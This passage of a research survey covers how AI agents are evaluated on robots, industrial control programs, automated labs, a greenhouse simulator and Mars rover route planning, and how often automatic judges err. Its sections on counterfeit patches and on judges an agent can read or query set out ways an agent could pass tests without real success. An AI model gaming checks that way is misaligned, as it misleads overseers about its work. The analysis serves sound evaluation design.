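Push-T is also one of the few tasks on which the same agents have been tested both in simulation and on a physical robot. The agents wrote rules for perceiving and pushing the block instead of training a network. In simulation, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 reached 95% success in about two hours, and Kimi Code with Kimi K2.6 took about twice as long. On the physical robot, two of the three agents failed.

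From the simulated results alone, all three appeared able to do the job and differed mainly in speed. Xiao and colleagues attribute the failures in the physical trials to friction, robot movement and block behaviour that varied between trials and between machines. This variation also makes it harder to improve a program. When an agent changes a rule and the next push goes better, the new rule may be better or the block may have slid differently, and the agent needs more trials to find out which.

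Three agents on one task are too few to show how often success in simulation carries over to physical robots. In *CaP-X*, a small model's cube-stacking program worked more often on a real arm than in simulation, but the supplied functions handled the cameras and joints. The ENPIRE agents had to deal with a sliding block. After the Push-T failures, the researchers encouraged agents to combine written rules with trained networks. The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* reports that Codex performed best in most cases.

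### More robots, less work from each

Xiao and colleagues also measured how efficiently the agents used their equipment. Mean robot utilisation is the share of the research time that a robot spends running experiments. It falls when an agent reads logs, writes code or waits for the language model while the robot stands idle. Mean token utilisation is the number of tokens the whole group of agents uses per minute.

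Each robot station had its own agent. The agents shared their code through Git, a version-control system, and could copy or merge changes that had worked at other stations. Going from one station to eight cut the time to master Push-T from about five hours to two, and the time to master pin insertion from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes.

On Push-T, one robot finished in five hours and eight robots finished in two, so the larger group was about two and a half times as fast but used 16 robot-hours instead of five. Utilisation per robot fell as the group grew, because the agents spent more time summarising one another's work and less time running experiments. Token use per minute grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents up to four, then rose sharply at eight, so the total tokens needed for a working controller increased much faster than the time decreased.

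The faster result may justify the expense for a laboratory with idle robots and a deadline. When robot time is scarce, notes from earlier experiments may help more than extra robots. After the pin experiments, the agents wrote down how their training methods had developed. New agents given these notes reached a high success rate at inserting graphics cards, a different task that also requires precise alignment.

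## Industrial plants, laboratories and field operations

The ENPIRE agents could jam a pin, free it and try again, but this kind of trial and error is often impractical in industrial plants and field operations. Operators of a chemical plant cannot let a tank overflow as a test, a greenhouse trial takes half a year, and nobody can return a rover on Mars to its starting point. Li and colleagues note that a model of the equipment can replace physical trials where those are not allowed. The rest of the evidence comes from supervised runs and from case reports of something a team did once or a few times.

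### A tank that must not overflow

Most factories and process plants rely on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), industrial computers that read sensors and control motors, valves, conveyors and grippers. A PLC works in repeated scans, each often taking no more than a few hundredths of a second. In each scan, it reads its inputs, runs its program from start to finish and updates its outputs. Engineers write many of these programs in Structured Text, a standard language that resembles ordinary code.

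Suppose a PLC has to keep a 1,000-litre tank supplied with water:

```
IF Level <= 300.0 THEN
    Inlet := TRUE;
ELSIF Level >= 950.0 THEN
    Inlet := FALSE;
END_IF;
```

`Level` is the sensor reading in litres, and `Inlet` opens the filling valve. The program compiles and uses the right signals. A formal verifier, which proves whether a program can ever break a stated rule, would confirm that the program commands the valve to close whenever the reading is 950 or more.

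But the valve needs time to close. If water enters at 20 litres a second and the flow falls steadily to zero over 4 seconds, another 20 × 4 / 2 = 40 litres enter and the level stops at 990. A valve that takes 6 seconds lets in 60 litres, and the tank overflows by 10. The checks miss this because they examine only the code, not the valve or the water. A test against a simulated tank would find the fault if it included a slow valve. Lowering the threshold to 930 litres would prevent the overflow.

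### Control programs in a simulated plant

Early work on PLC programs mostly checked the code. LLM4PLC, a 2024 system, ran a language model's programs through a grammar checker, a compiler and a formal verifier, and returned the errors to the model. According to *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), this raised the pass rate from 47% to 72% on a manufacturing testbed.

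*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds a simulation of the plant. After each scan, the simulator moves the devices and workpieces and calculates the sensor readings for the next scan. The 100 tasks are synthetic but based on control patterns in industrial PLC programs and engineering documents. Each program runs under several conditions, such as with faster or slower devices, for a total of 473 cases. In one typical fault, the program closes a gripper, waits a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper takes longer than the fixed time to close, the lift goes up without the workpiece.

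Six models wrote three programs for each task. They had to submit each program in a single reply, without tools or a chance to revise. The success rates below combine both kinds of task, moving devices and handling material.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Successful runs that broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 84% | 25% | 16 of 889 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97% | 83% | 14% | 57 of 868 |
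| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 69% | 19% | 71 of 758 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81% | 72% | 3% | 42 of 698 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 75% | 51% | 1% | 52 of 543 |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 1% | 0% | 4 of 31 |

Easy tasks involve one basic function, medium tasks combine several functions of one job, and hard tasks have independent jobs that share equipment. The hard tasks also have far more signals, an average of 128 in the device-moving tasks compared with 9 in the easy ones, so sharing equipment may not be the only reason for the drop in success. When Kim and colleagues doubled the deadline for the same programs, only 44 of 8,514 runs changed from failure to success and 11 changed the other way, which suggests that most of the failing programs were stuck or wrong rather than just slow.

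The judge scores safety separately, in the last column, because a program can deliver the workpiece and still move a device when an interlock, a rule that blocks unsafe combinations of actions, forbids it. Failed runs broke rules more often than successful ones. In the hard device-moving tasks, 65% of GPT-5.5's runs in the simulated plant broke at least one rule.

### What the checks let through

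Kim and colleagues also tested four systems that check and repair a program before submitting it, including a version of LLM4PLC. All four used GPT-5.5, and none did clearly better than GPT-5.5 writing the program in one go. One of them, SemaPLC, typically used about 45 times as many tokens per task.

Compilation was a weak guide to success, as in the firmware tests. AutoPLC, another of the systems, wrote programs that passed an industrial compiler for 94 tasks, but 40% of those programs' runs in the simulated plant failed or broke a safety rule.

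Formal verification seemed to work better when it finished in time. For 11 tasks, the Agents4PLC system wrote a program and proved that it obeyed rules derived from the task description. Those programs succeeded in 37 of 40 runs and never broke a safety rule. However, verification ran out of time on 69 of the 100 tasks, and the 11 verified tasks may have been easier than average.

The three failures appear to come from a single program, which had to release a workpiece onto a receiver. A sensor confirms that the workpiece has arrived, but the program took its signal to mean that the receiver was ready, so it waited for the workpiece to arrive before letting go. In the simulated plant, the gripper stayed closed for all 1,600 scans. The verifier had approved the program because the rules contained the same misreading. A proof of this kind shows only that the code follows the rules, and here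 the same model had written both.

The plant is also simulated, and Kim and colleagues have not compared the simulation with measurements from physical equipment. They did have four practitioners review every task description, and they confirmed that each of 542 deliberately faulty programs triggered the rule meant to catch it. The bigger limitation is that no model could test its program in the simulated plant before submitting it. Active testing helped EmbedGym's agents, and an agent that could see the gripper stay closed might well correct its program. PLCWorld's scores are a fair estimate of how well models program a plant without testing, but they probably underestimate how well an agent would do if it could test its program in simulation first.

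### Who does what in an automated laboratory

Laboratory equipment can repeat an experiment thousands of times, which allows trial and error, but each round costs money and takes days or weeks. Using the equipment involves choosing experiments, writing instructions for the machines, and dealing with faults. Reports of AI-run laboratories often credit the model with all three jobs.

Automated experiment cycles are older than language models. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* describes Adam, a "robot scientist" whose discoveries about yeast metabolism appeared in 2009. Adam generated hypotheses, tested them with its own equipment and used the results, and people later confirmed its conclusions by hand. Completing such a cycle therefore does not by itself show what a language model contributes.

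*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, a system that used GPT-4 to plan two well-known types of chemical reaction and write the Python code for a liquid-handling robot. Its first program used the wrong name for a function of the heating and shaking module, so the system searched the robot's documentation and corrected the call. The reactions produced the intended compounds, though people still moved the plates between instruments.

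The largest recent case concerns cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals instead of living cells. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how OpenAI's GPT-5 searched for cheaper mixtures in a laboratory owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Over six months, GPT-5 designed 480 plates with 29,527 different mixtures. The best one produced a fluorescent test protein at $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe.

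GPT-5 chose the experiments. It submitted each plate design as a file listing the contents of every well, and a checking program rejected designs that the equipment could not carry out. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the machine protocols, and their software converted the designs into runs. Smith and colleagues say they deliberately did not have GPT-5 write or debug protocols, so that it would focus on the biology. The study therefore provides no evidence that GPT-5 could have programmed the laboratory.

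People also handled most of the faults. In the first round, identical reactions on a plate gave widely different yields. GPT-5 criticised this in its notes, and Ginkgo's staff then diluted some stock solutions, changed others that had formed solid particles, and tested the new ones by hand. Only two of the 480 plates had basic design errors, but all of them had already passed a checking program. In one, GPT-5 tried to override a fixed volume to make room for other ingredients, and the team tightened the program. In the other, a unit conversion was wrong by a factor of a thousand, so every well received only sugars and no protein formed. The team had GPT-5 generate about twice as many designs as it needed because some did not pass the check.

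### Where the 40% saving came from

The primary account supports the 40% saving, but GPT-5's choices explain only part of it. The price per gram depends on the cost of a litre of mixture and the amount of protein it yields. The best mixture yielded 3.04 grams per litre at $422 per gram, so a litre cost about $1,283, compared with $1,676 for the published recipe. By the paper's figures, about five sixths of that difference came from using less cell extract and less DNA. The laboratory's protocol fixed the amounts of both, while GPT-5 chose the other ingredients.

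Those ingredients still had to work with less extract and DNA, and the best mixture yielded 27% more protein than the published recipe. However, halfway through the study, Ginkgo's staff switched to a different DNA design and improved the preparation of the extract, while GPT-5 received internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper with the published recipe. Results improved sharply in the next round, but the study cannot separate the effects of these changes. The figures for the published recipe also come from that paper, and nobody tested the two recipes side by side with the same extract.

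OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) did not compare GPT-5 with a conventional optimisation program searching the same ingredients, which would have shown what GPT-5 added. OpenAI acknowledges that it has shown the result for only one protein and one system. When the team tried one of the top mixtures on twelve other proteins, the mixture produced six of them in amounts large enough to see with a standard laboratory test.

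### Models that write the instructions

Khalil, Elsawah and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-driven workflow for the accelerated optimization of cell-free protein synthesis*, also automated the search for better mixtures, but used a statistical method to choose the experiments. ChatGPT-4 wrote the code for the design stage, and nobody revised it by hand. In OpenAI's case, the language model's role was closer to directing the research.

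Zhang and colleagues' enzyme-engineering system comes closer to combining the two roles. According to *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering*, its language models read the instruments' status and turn written requests into protocols the machines can run. After three rounds without human direction, the system found an enzyme that made 37% fewer DNA-sequencing errors than a commercial one.

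There is less evidence on how well AI systems handle faults than on any other job. Faults are particularly hard to handle in a cloud laboratory because customers operate it remotely, by submitting code, and *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* points out that they cannot easily inspect what happened to a sample. A model that knows the subject may also be unable to use the equipment competently. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites a 2025 evaluation in *Nature Communications* in which models that answered questions well were not reliably good at laboratory work.

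A fault can also be mistaken for progress. For instance, if an optical experiment is scored by the brightness of a spot, stray light will raise the score. *OPERA* (2026) describes a system in which four language models operated three optical instruments and received feedback from physical checks as well as the score. The checks suppressed score increases that came without a physical improvement.

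A-Lab, an automated laboratory for making inorganic materials, became well known in 2023 for the new compounds it was said to have made. In January 2026, its authors revised their claims about the materials' novelty and the synthesis outcomes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* therefore cites A-Lab as proof that the equipment worked together, not for its number of new materials.

### A year of greenhouse experiments

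*SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) centres on a comparison with a conventional optimiser, which OpenAI's study lacked. An agent runs a simulated greenhouse with four compartments for one year. It chooses six settings for each crop, including temperature, carbon dioxide and hours of extra light. A crop takes 180 days, so there is time for about two per compartment. After planting, the agent cannot change that crop's settings and can only let it grow or destroy it. At the end of the year, the agent recommends one set of settings, and its score is the average profit per square metre that those settings earn in three other years' weather.

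Three inexpensive language models ran the greenhouse at 48 simulated sites with different crop varieties, buildings and prices. They were compared with Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that uses past trials to predict the results of untried settings, then tests one predicted to do better. The optimiser started from a standard grower's setting, which earned 29.34 euros without any experiments.

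| | Initial recommendation, euros per m² | After a year of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | 29.34 | 33.62 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 28.35 | 29.62 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 26.86 | 28.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.36 | 28.02 |

All three agents finished 4 to 5.6 euros below the optimiser, and only DeepSeek V4.1 Flash improved on its own first guess by more than chance could easily explain. In at least 94% of their campaigns, the agents planted nothing new until the first crops had finished, so measurements taken during the season could not influence the next planting. The optimiser staggered its crops but gained nothing from those measurements either, so planting in batches is unlikely to explain much of the gap. Ding and Feng also had other methods make the final recommendation from the agents' data, and the results hardly changed. The agents probably fell short because of where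 they started and which settings they tried.

Ding and Feng acknowledge that the comparison favours the optimiser, which began with the grower's setting and a statistical model tuned on other simulated sites, while the agents had neither. In a pilot at eight sites, an ordinary Bayesian optimiser without this knowledge finished 7.3 euros below the grower's setting. The comparison is therefore good evidence that an informed optimiser beats uninformed agents, but much weaker evidence that Bayesian optimisation plans experiments better than a language model. Giving the agents the same starting point would be a fairer test.

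The size of the gap also depends on the setup. Partway through the study, Ding and Feng found that their software was passing some settings to the optimiser in the wrong order. Fixing this and rerunning the affected campaigns raised the optimiser's average from 31.10 to 33.62 euros and its lead over GLM-5.3 Flash from 1.4 euros, which could have been chance, to 4 euros. When they increased the heat exchange through the side walls at 16 sites, the gap between the optimiser and the agents shrank, and MiMo V2.6 Flash drew level. The simulator also failed a comparison with outside data on temperature and humidity. Each campaign cost only 5 to 8 cents in model fees, and stronger models may well do better.

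### Two drives on Mars

Signals take about twenty minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so drivers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) cannot control a rover directly. They plan a series of waypoints, send them, and see the result later. A mistake can end a mission. In 2009 the rover Spirit drove into a sand trap and never got out.

On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover followed waypoints that Claude had planned, driving 210 m on the first day and 246 m on the second, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Claude worked from orbital images and data on the slope of the ground. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude then built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised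 it, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which JPL developed for an earlier pair of rovers.

The engineers ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, including its predicted positions. They also reviewed the route and made minor changes. In one narrow corridor, ground-level pictures gave a clearer view of the sand ripples on both sides, and the drivers divided the route there more finely than Claude had. JPL's article describes the route as planned without human route planners and says that the AI used the same images and data that those planners use. Anthropic, however, mentions the drivers' changes and says that Claude had not seen the ground-level pictures. The rover's own navigation software can steer around obstacles between waypoints, so Claude did not drive the rover.

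The two drives show that a route drafted by Claude, with JPL's preparation, checks and corrections, took a rover 456 m across Mars. They don't establish a success rate, because two successes in two drives are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate as low as 16%, and even that figure assumes the drives were a fair sample of Martian terrain. The rate would also describe the whole procedure, since nobody sent the uncorrected route to the rover. To estimate how reliable Claude is without the drivers, JPL could have it plan many past drives and count how often experts or the simulator find a dangerous waypoint.

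The engineers estimate that Claude will halve the time needed to plan a route. Confirming this would require an uplift study on comparable routes that counts the time spent gathering data for Claude and correcting its plans.

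## How often the scores are wrong

Most robot studies rely on automatic judges, and nobody reviews each verdict the way JPL's engineers reviewed Claude's route before the rover drove it. A judge can accept a failed attempt or reject a successful one. In the firmware tests, many programs passed simple checks and then malfunctioned on the hardware. Several studies from 2026 measured how often the judges of robot tasks make such mistakes, and how well simulated results match those of physical robots.

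### Judging success from video

Many robotics teams use a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to decide whether a robot succeeded. The model receives the instruction and a recording of the attempt. Its verdict may count towards a score, select training data or reward a policy. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public collections, 12 of them recorded on physical robots. Each collection came with its own labels of success and failure.

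They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures a judge gets right and the share of successes it gets right. The results of one judge, RoboFAC-7B, illustrate why plain accuracy can mislead. On 60 attempts from its developers' own collection, it gave these verdicts:

| | Judged a failure | Judged a success | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 failed attempts | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| 30 successful attempts | 28 | 2 | 7% |

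The judge's balanced accuracy is (1.00 + 0.07) / 2 = 0.53, barely above the 0.50 expected from a coin toss. Its developers had reported an accuracy of 80.6%, but their test contained 960 failures and only 244 successes, so a judge that called every attempt a failure would have been right 79.7% of the time.

The best of the 13 judges, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.77. All five judges trained to detect robot failures scored below the general models they were built from, although two of the differences were negligible. *I-FailSense* (2025) reports 90% accuracy for a detector on simulated data like its training data, while a detector from the same researchers scored 0.50 in FailBench. The two tests cover different kinds of failure, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that a judge's accuracy on familiar data is a poor guide to its accuracy elsewhere.

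Judges did best when an object's movement showed the outcome. On small-parts assembly, where success depends on contact, none scored above 0.60. Judges also tended to rate unclear cases as successes. In one video, an apple falls from the gripper on its way to a bowl. Gemma-4-31B-it, the second-best judge, rated this a success and described the apple as visible in the bowl. Cropping the images to the relevant area improved Gemini 3 Flash's score by only about two points. Force measurements might help more with contact, but FailBench gave the judges only images and instructions. It also didn't include the strongest models of autumn 2026, which may do better.

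If a judge accepts 90% of successful attempts and 36% of failed ones, its balanced accuracy is 0.77. It would give a robot that succeeds 20% of the time a score of 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.47, and a robot that succeeds 80% of the time a score of 0.79. The weaker robot's score would be more than twice its true success rate, and the gap between the two robots would shrink from 60 percentage points to 32.

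If a team knows both error rates, it can correct the score:

true rate = (reported rate − 0.36) / (0.90 − 0.36)

For the weaker robot, this gives back 20%. But a judge's error rates vary between tasks, so the team would have to estimate them by having people check a sample of its own trials.

### When the rule and the instruction disagree

Checking the simulator's state against a rule avoids the need to interpret video, but the rule may require something the instruction never mentioned. *OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) found many such cases when it gave coding agents a terminal, some documentation and basic tools for controlling simulated robots through ROS 2. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code succeeded in 99% of trials on CaP-Bench, 87% on LIBERO-PRO and 39% on RoboCasa365, a collection of kitchen tasks. The researchers then compared the final states of 413 failed trials with the benchmark's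 success rule.

| Main cause of failure | LIBERO-PRO | CaP-Bench | RoboCasa365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rule required something the instruction left out | 42 | 1 | 36 |
| Success rule contradicted the instruction | 17 | 0 | 2 |
| Agent ran out of time or turns because of undocumented equipment behaviour | 15 | 0 | 125 |
| Object or force was beyond the robot's limits | 12 | 0 | 63 |
| Agent made an error | 18 | 6 | 76 |
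| Total | 104 | 7 | 302 |

The first two causes account for 98 of the 413 failures (24%), and for 59 of the 104 on LIBERO-PRO (57%). In 14 trials, the agent opened a drawer by 62 to 136 mm, but the rule required more than 140 mm. In another task, the agent was told to put the left moka pot on the stove. It put the pot within 1.2 mm of the burner's centre but failed because the rule checked the other pot.

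If the judge had accepted all 59 of those LIBERO-PRO attempts, the success rate would have been 94% instead of 87%. Chu and colleagues examined only failures, so nobody knows how many successes were also scored wrongly.

Unstated rules also distort comparisons with learned policies. In the benchmark's demonstrations, the drawer ends up open by a median of 156 mm. A policy trained on them can learn the required distance by imitation, while an agent that sees only the instruction has to guess it.

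### Patches that hide a fault

A software patch can let a robot pass a test without fixing the defect. *RoboBugBench* (Tuzikov, 2026) studied this problem with 33 real defects in Nav2, a navigation system for ROS 2. The model receives the faulty source files and a description of how the robot failed, and submits one patch. The benchmark compiles the patched software and runs each test mission three times in a simulator. A separate mission checks that the patch hasn't broken something that used to work.

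Claude Fable 5 repaired 12 of the 33 defects, Claude Opus 5 repaired 10 and Claude Sonnet 5 repaired 8. These differences are too small to rank the models. Together, the models succeeded in 12 of 18 attempts when the main question was whether the software kept running, but in only 18 of 81 when the judge had to assess the robot's behaviour.

To test the judge, Tuzikov wrote counterfeit patches for 11 of the defects. One defect made the software divide by zero and crash when an operator set a certain parameter to zero. A correct patch changes the zero to a permitted value. The counterfeit reports that it has accepted the operator's setting but stores it where no other code reads it. This prevents the crash, but the operator can no longer change the parameter.

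The benchmark's acceptance rule passed all 11 counterfeits. It also passed five correct patches, so a test without counterfeits would have made the rule look perfect.

The rule checks whether each run falls within a permitted range. Tuzikov also tried a stricter rule, which tests whether the runs as a group differ statistically from those of a known correct repair. It rejected 4 of the 11 counterfeits and none of the five correct patches. With a looser significance threshold, it rejected 7 counterfeits but also one correct patch. Five correct patches are too few to estimate how often either version would reject a correct one.

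More runs would not expose every counterfeit patch, because no rule based on the robot's movements can distinguish two patches that make it move the same way. The judge would need to record something inside the software, such as the parameter value that the program actually used.

The acceptance rule can also reject correct patches, because all three runs have to pass. If a correct patch passes 90% of individual runs, the rule accepts it only 0.9³ = 73% of the time. The best score of 12 out of 33 could therefore be too high or too low. Tuzikov designed the counterfeits with full knowledge of the defects and the checks, so they show what the rule can miss but don't measure how often models submit such patches.

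*RoboDx* (2026) makes it possible to count incomplete repairs because the researchers planted its faults in working navigation software and know about all of them. A Claude Opus model's patches passed every hidden check, including 21 simulated missions, on 98 of 100 tasks, but patches that passed often left one of the faults in place.

### Judges that an agent can read or query

Access to the simulator or the judge can let an agent score well without the skill a test is meant to measure. In the earlier example, a wheeled robot must stop half a metre from a wall. If its program can read the exact distance from the simulator, it will pass even if the code for the distance sensor is wrong. If the program can query the judge after every movement, it can move the robot forward a centimetre at a time until it passes. An agent that can edit the simulator's state can place the robot in the right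 spot without driving it there.

Repeated queries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. The video judge in the earlier calculation accepted 36% of failed attempts. If its errors were independent, the chance that it would accept at least one of five failed attempts would be 1 − 0.64⁵, or 89%. An agent that stopped at the first acceptance would appear successful in most trials even if every attempt failed.

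A sealed judge runs where the agent can't read or change it. In the Embodied First Exam, Wang and colleagues run the judge in a separate container, an isolated software environment. In the Standard and Realtime settings, the simulator also runs outside the agent's container. For tasks taken from older benchmarks, they removed the expert policies and demonstrations that an agent could have copied.

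Denying agents access to the scoring system doesn't prevent every shortcut, such as the borrowed walking network in the exam's soccer match. The scoring rules can also be wrong. The agents in OpenRUA had no access to the success rules, but one of those rules checked the wrong moka pot.

### Simulation can keep the order and miss the rate

Even a judge that makes no mistakes in simulation can't establish what a physical robot will do. *Agentic RSR* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested the move from simulation to a physical robot on 18 tasks. An agent first used a video to rebuild a real workspace in a simulator. GPT-6 Astra in Codex then developed a program for the task in three rounds. It had exact object positions in the first round and had to rely on cameras in the second. In the third, the starting positions, camera and movements varied.

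The agent completed 10 of the 18 tasks in simulation, and 8 of those 10 also worked on the physical robot. That 80% is a rough estimate because it comes from only ten tasks. It also applies only to programs run under the agent's supervision, since the agent could observe the real scene, retry a step or switch to another one.

The rebuilt scenes all passed a visual check, with an average depth error of 8 cm, but the reference depths were estimated from the same video. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) cautions that methods for rebuilding and checking scenes show how a task behaves in simulation, not whether the simulation matches reality.

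A simulator preserves rank if the program that does better in simulation also does better on the robot. It predicts the success rate if a program that succeeds 80% of the time in simulation also succeeds about 80% of the time on the robot. An engineer choosing between two programs may need only the rank, but a factory manager deciding whether to install one needs the rate. Li, Feng and colleagues also tested two older methods, and the results show the difference between preserving rank and predicting the rate.

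| Method | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic RSR | 55.6% | 44.4% |
| Code as Policies | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Instruct2Act | 38.9% | 27.8% |

Agentic RSR came first in both settings, but the other two methods swapped places. SIMPLER, a 2024 project that compared robot policies in simulation and reality, measured such ranking errors by how much the misranked policies differed on the real robot. It takes the largest such difference for each policy, then averages these values across all policies. Here the average is (0 + 2.2 + 2.2) / 3, or about 1.5 percentage points. This error is small because the two methods that swapped places performed almost equally on the robot. The errors in the rates are much larger, from 11 to 24 points.

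These figures illustrate the distinction but are weak evidence about the simulator, because the physical trials of Code as Policies didn't fully match its simulated tasks. Its rate on the robot also averages individual attempts, while the other two methods' rates count completed tasks.

SIMPLER found a strong correlation between simulated and real results for the policies it tested. In FailBench, judges' rankings on simulated and real recordings were nearly identical. But the agreement between simulation and reality depends on the task. In ENPIRE, two agents that had mastered Push-T in simulation failed on the physical robot.

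Rankings from physical trials can also be uncertain. Navasardyan and colleagues note that robotics teams usually compare policies on 20 to 30 physical trials, too few to tell with confidence which policy is better. When a simulator disagrees with such a ranking, the physical ranking may be the wrong one.

### Harm that a success rate leaves out

A robot can finish its task and still cause damage, or finish a task it should have refused. The Embodied Safety Exam, one of Wang and colleagues' suites, mixes hazardous requests with harmless ones, so an agent that always obeys or always refuses should do badly. The suite also attaches safety rules to the stages of each task, and a robot has to obey them to complete a stage.

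GPT-6 Astra failed 28 of the 65 core tasks that have only a Standard test, most of which come from this suite. The total doesn't show how many of these failures involved breaking a safety rule and how many were ordinary mistakes, such as dropping an object. This difference may matter more than the success rate to someone deciding whether to put the robot in a kitchen.

Robocurve's September trials with harmful instructions counted attempts and completions separately. MolmoAct2 completed far fewer of the harmful tasks than GPT-6 Astra, mainly because it was less capable. It still attempted 71 of them, so it would become more dangerous if its developers improved its motor skills without teaching it to refuse. A failed attempt makes a model look safer in such a test, even when the attempt failed because the robot's arm overheated.

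### Five facts behind one score

Li and colleagues identify five facts that reports on physical agents rarely state: cost, variance, whether the agent can consult the judge, how often the judge is wrong, and how simulated results relate to real-world results. OpenRUA's 87% score on LIBERO-PRO is a useful example because Chu and colleagues published more of this information than most reports include.

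| Fact | What is known about the 87% |
|---|---|
| Cost | $18.90 per success at list prices, on one of the benchmark's four groups of tasks |
| Variance | One run through the benchmark, with ten trials per task |
| Judge visibility | The agent could not see the success rule or the exact object positions |
| Judge error | 59 of 104 failures involved an unstated or contradictory rule; no estimate for the successes |
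| Link to hardware | None measured |

A model's token price is a poor guide to the cost of a success. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest token prices of the three Claude models, but it cost $93.30 per success because it needed many more turns and succeeded in only 24% of trials. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest token prices and cost $11.20 per success on the same group of tasks.

The variance comes mostly from the choice of tasks. Opus 5 succeeded in all ten trials on five of the 20 tasks in that group and failed all ten on three. A different selection of tasks could change the score a lot, even if rerunning the same tasks changed it very little.

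The score is more convincing because the agent had no access to the judge. Harness VLA, a competing system that scored 82% on the same benchmark, could consult the success rule during its trials.

The largest gap is the lack of tests on hardware. The simulation paused while the agent was thinking, and its sensors didn't reproduce all the noise, missing depth readings and calibration errors of real ones. Multiplying 87% by the 80% from Agentic RSR would not give a usable estimate, because the 80% comes from different tasks, robots and programs. To get one, Chu and colleagues would need to run a sample of the same tasks on a physical arm.

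## Measuring progress over time

OpenRUA's 87% is one model's result at one point in time. The pace of improvement is harder to establish. Readers of the newsletter Understanding Robots often ask about it, but according to the newsletter, probably no one knows.

A test can track progress if successive models take it with the same task, access to information and resets, harness, budget and judge. Otherwise, a change in conditions can raise the score even if the model hasn't improved. In Robocurve's bottle trials, new controls alone raised Astra's successes from 5 in 10 to 10 in 10.

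Keeping the harness constant can understate a new model's ability, because models do better in a harness that suits them. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 12 points lower on the Embodied First Exam in Claude Code than in Codex. But giving each model its best harness mixes progress in the models with progress in the software around them. A long series would ideally report scores from both approaches.

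A measure of progress would also need enough trials to tell a real change from luck. Nvidia's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* calculates that it takes 1,030 runs to estimate a 90% success rate to within about 2 percentage points.

### Few tests that anyone repeats

Robotics has many benchmarks but few leaderboards that stay up to date, according to It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* PolaRiS, for example, produces results that agree well with real-world performance, but its developers chose the entrants when they wrote their paper and do not update the leaderboard. With physical robots, comparable evaluations usually depend on heavy standardisation, as Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) point out in *RoboArena*, and a laboratory would have to maintain that standardisation for years while its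 robot arms wear out.

Anthropic's quadruped test covers several generations of models, but it includes only Anthropic's models and runs only in simulation. Project Fetch repeated its tasks after ten months, but without the people who had worked with the first model.

Testing old and new models together avoids some of these problems. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, did this with AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1, which it released on 25 November 2026. According to Laurente-Ticong, nine language models wrote code to direct a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid through ten household and industrial tasks, while a separate controller kept the robot balanced. Each model had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself before being tested in rooms with new layouts and lighting.

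| Model line | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Astra | GPT-6 Astra: 46.1 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 71.0 |
| OpenAI's Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol: 33.1 | GPT-6.2 Sol: 53.7 |
| Anthropic's Fable | Claude Fable 5.1: 29.1 | Claude Fable 5.2: 57.5 |

These are progress scores out of 100. GPT-6.2 Astra finished 61 of its 100 attempts. The test covers only ten simulated tasks, but a 25-point gain between two Astra models that OpenAI released just eleven weeks apart is large. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Neon scored almost the same, at 45.5 and 46.2.

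### The Robot Intelligence Index

In *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the company Playground claimed that robot control was improving much faster than before. The report presents ratings from Playground's Robot Intelligence Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Playground also invites developers to have their models evaluated, so it benefits when they believe the field is moving fast and want a place in the ranking.

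The index works like a chess rating. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark, so

odds = 10^(rating difference / 400).

A gain of about 120 points (400 × log₁₀ 2) doubles the odds. The reference model is π0, a vision-language-action model that led the index in October 2024 and has a rating of about 1250. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, has a rating of 2051. The difference of 801 points corresponds to odds of about 100 to 1.

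Playground reports that the leading system's odds of outscoring π0 doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September. On five benchmarks for which it has data since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in the next three months.

### Beating an old model by 100 to 1

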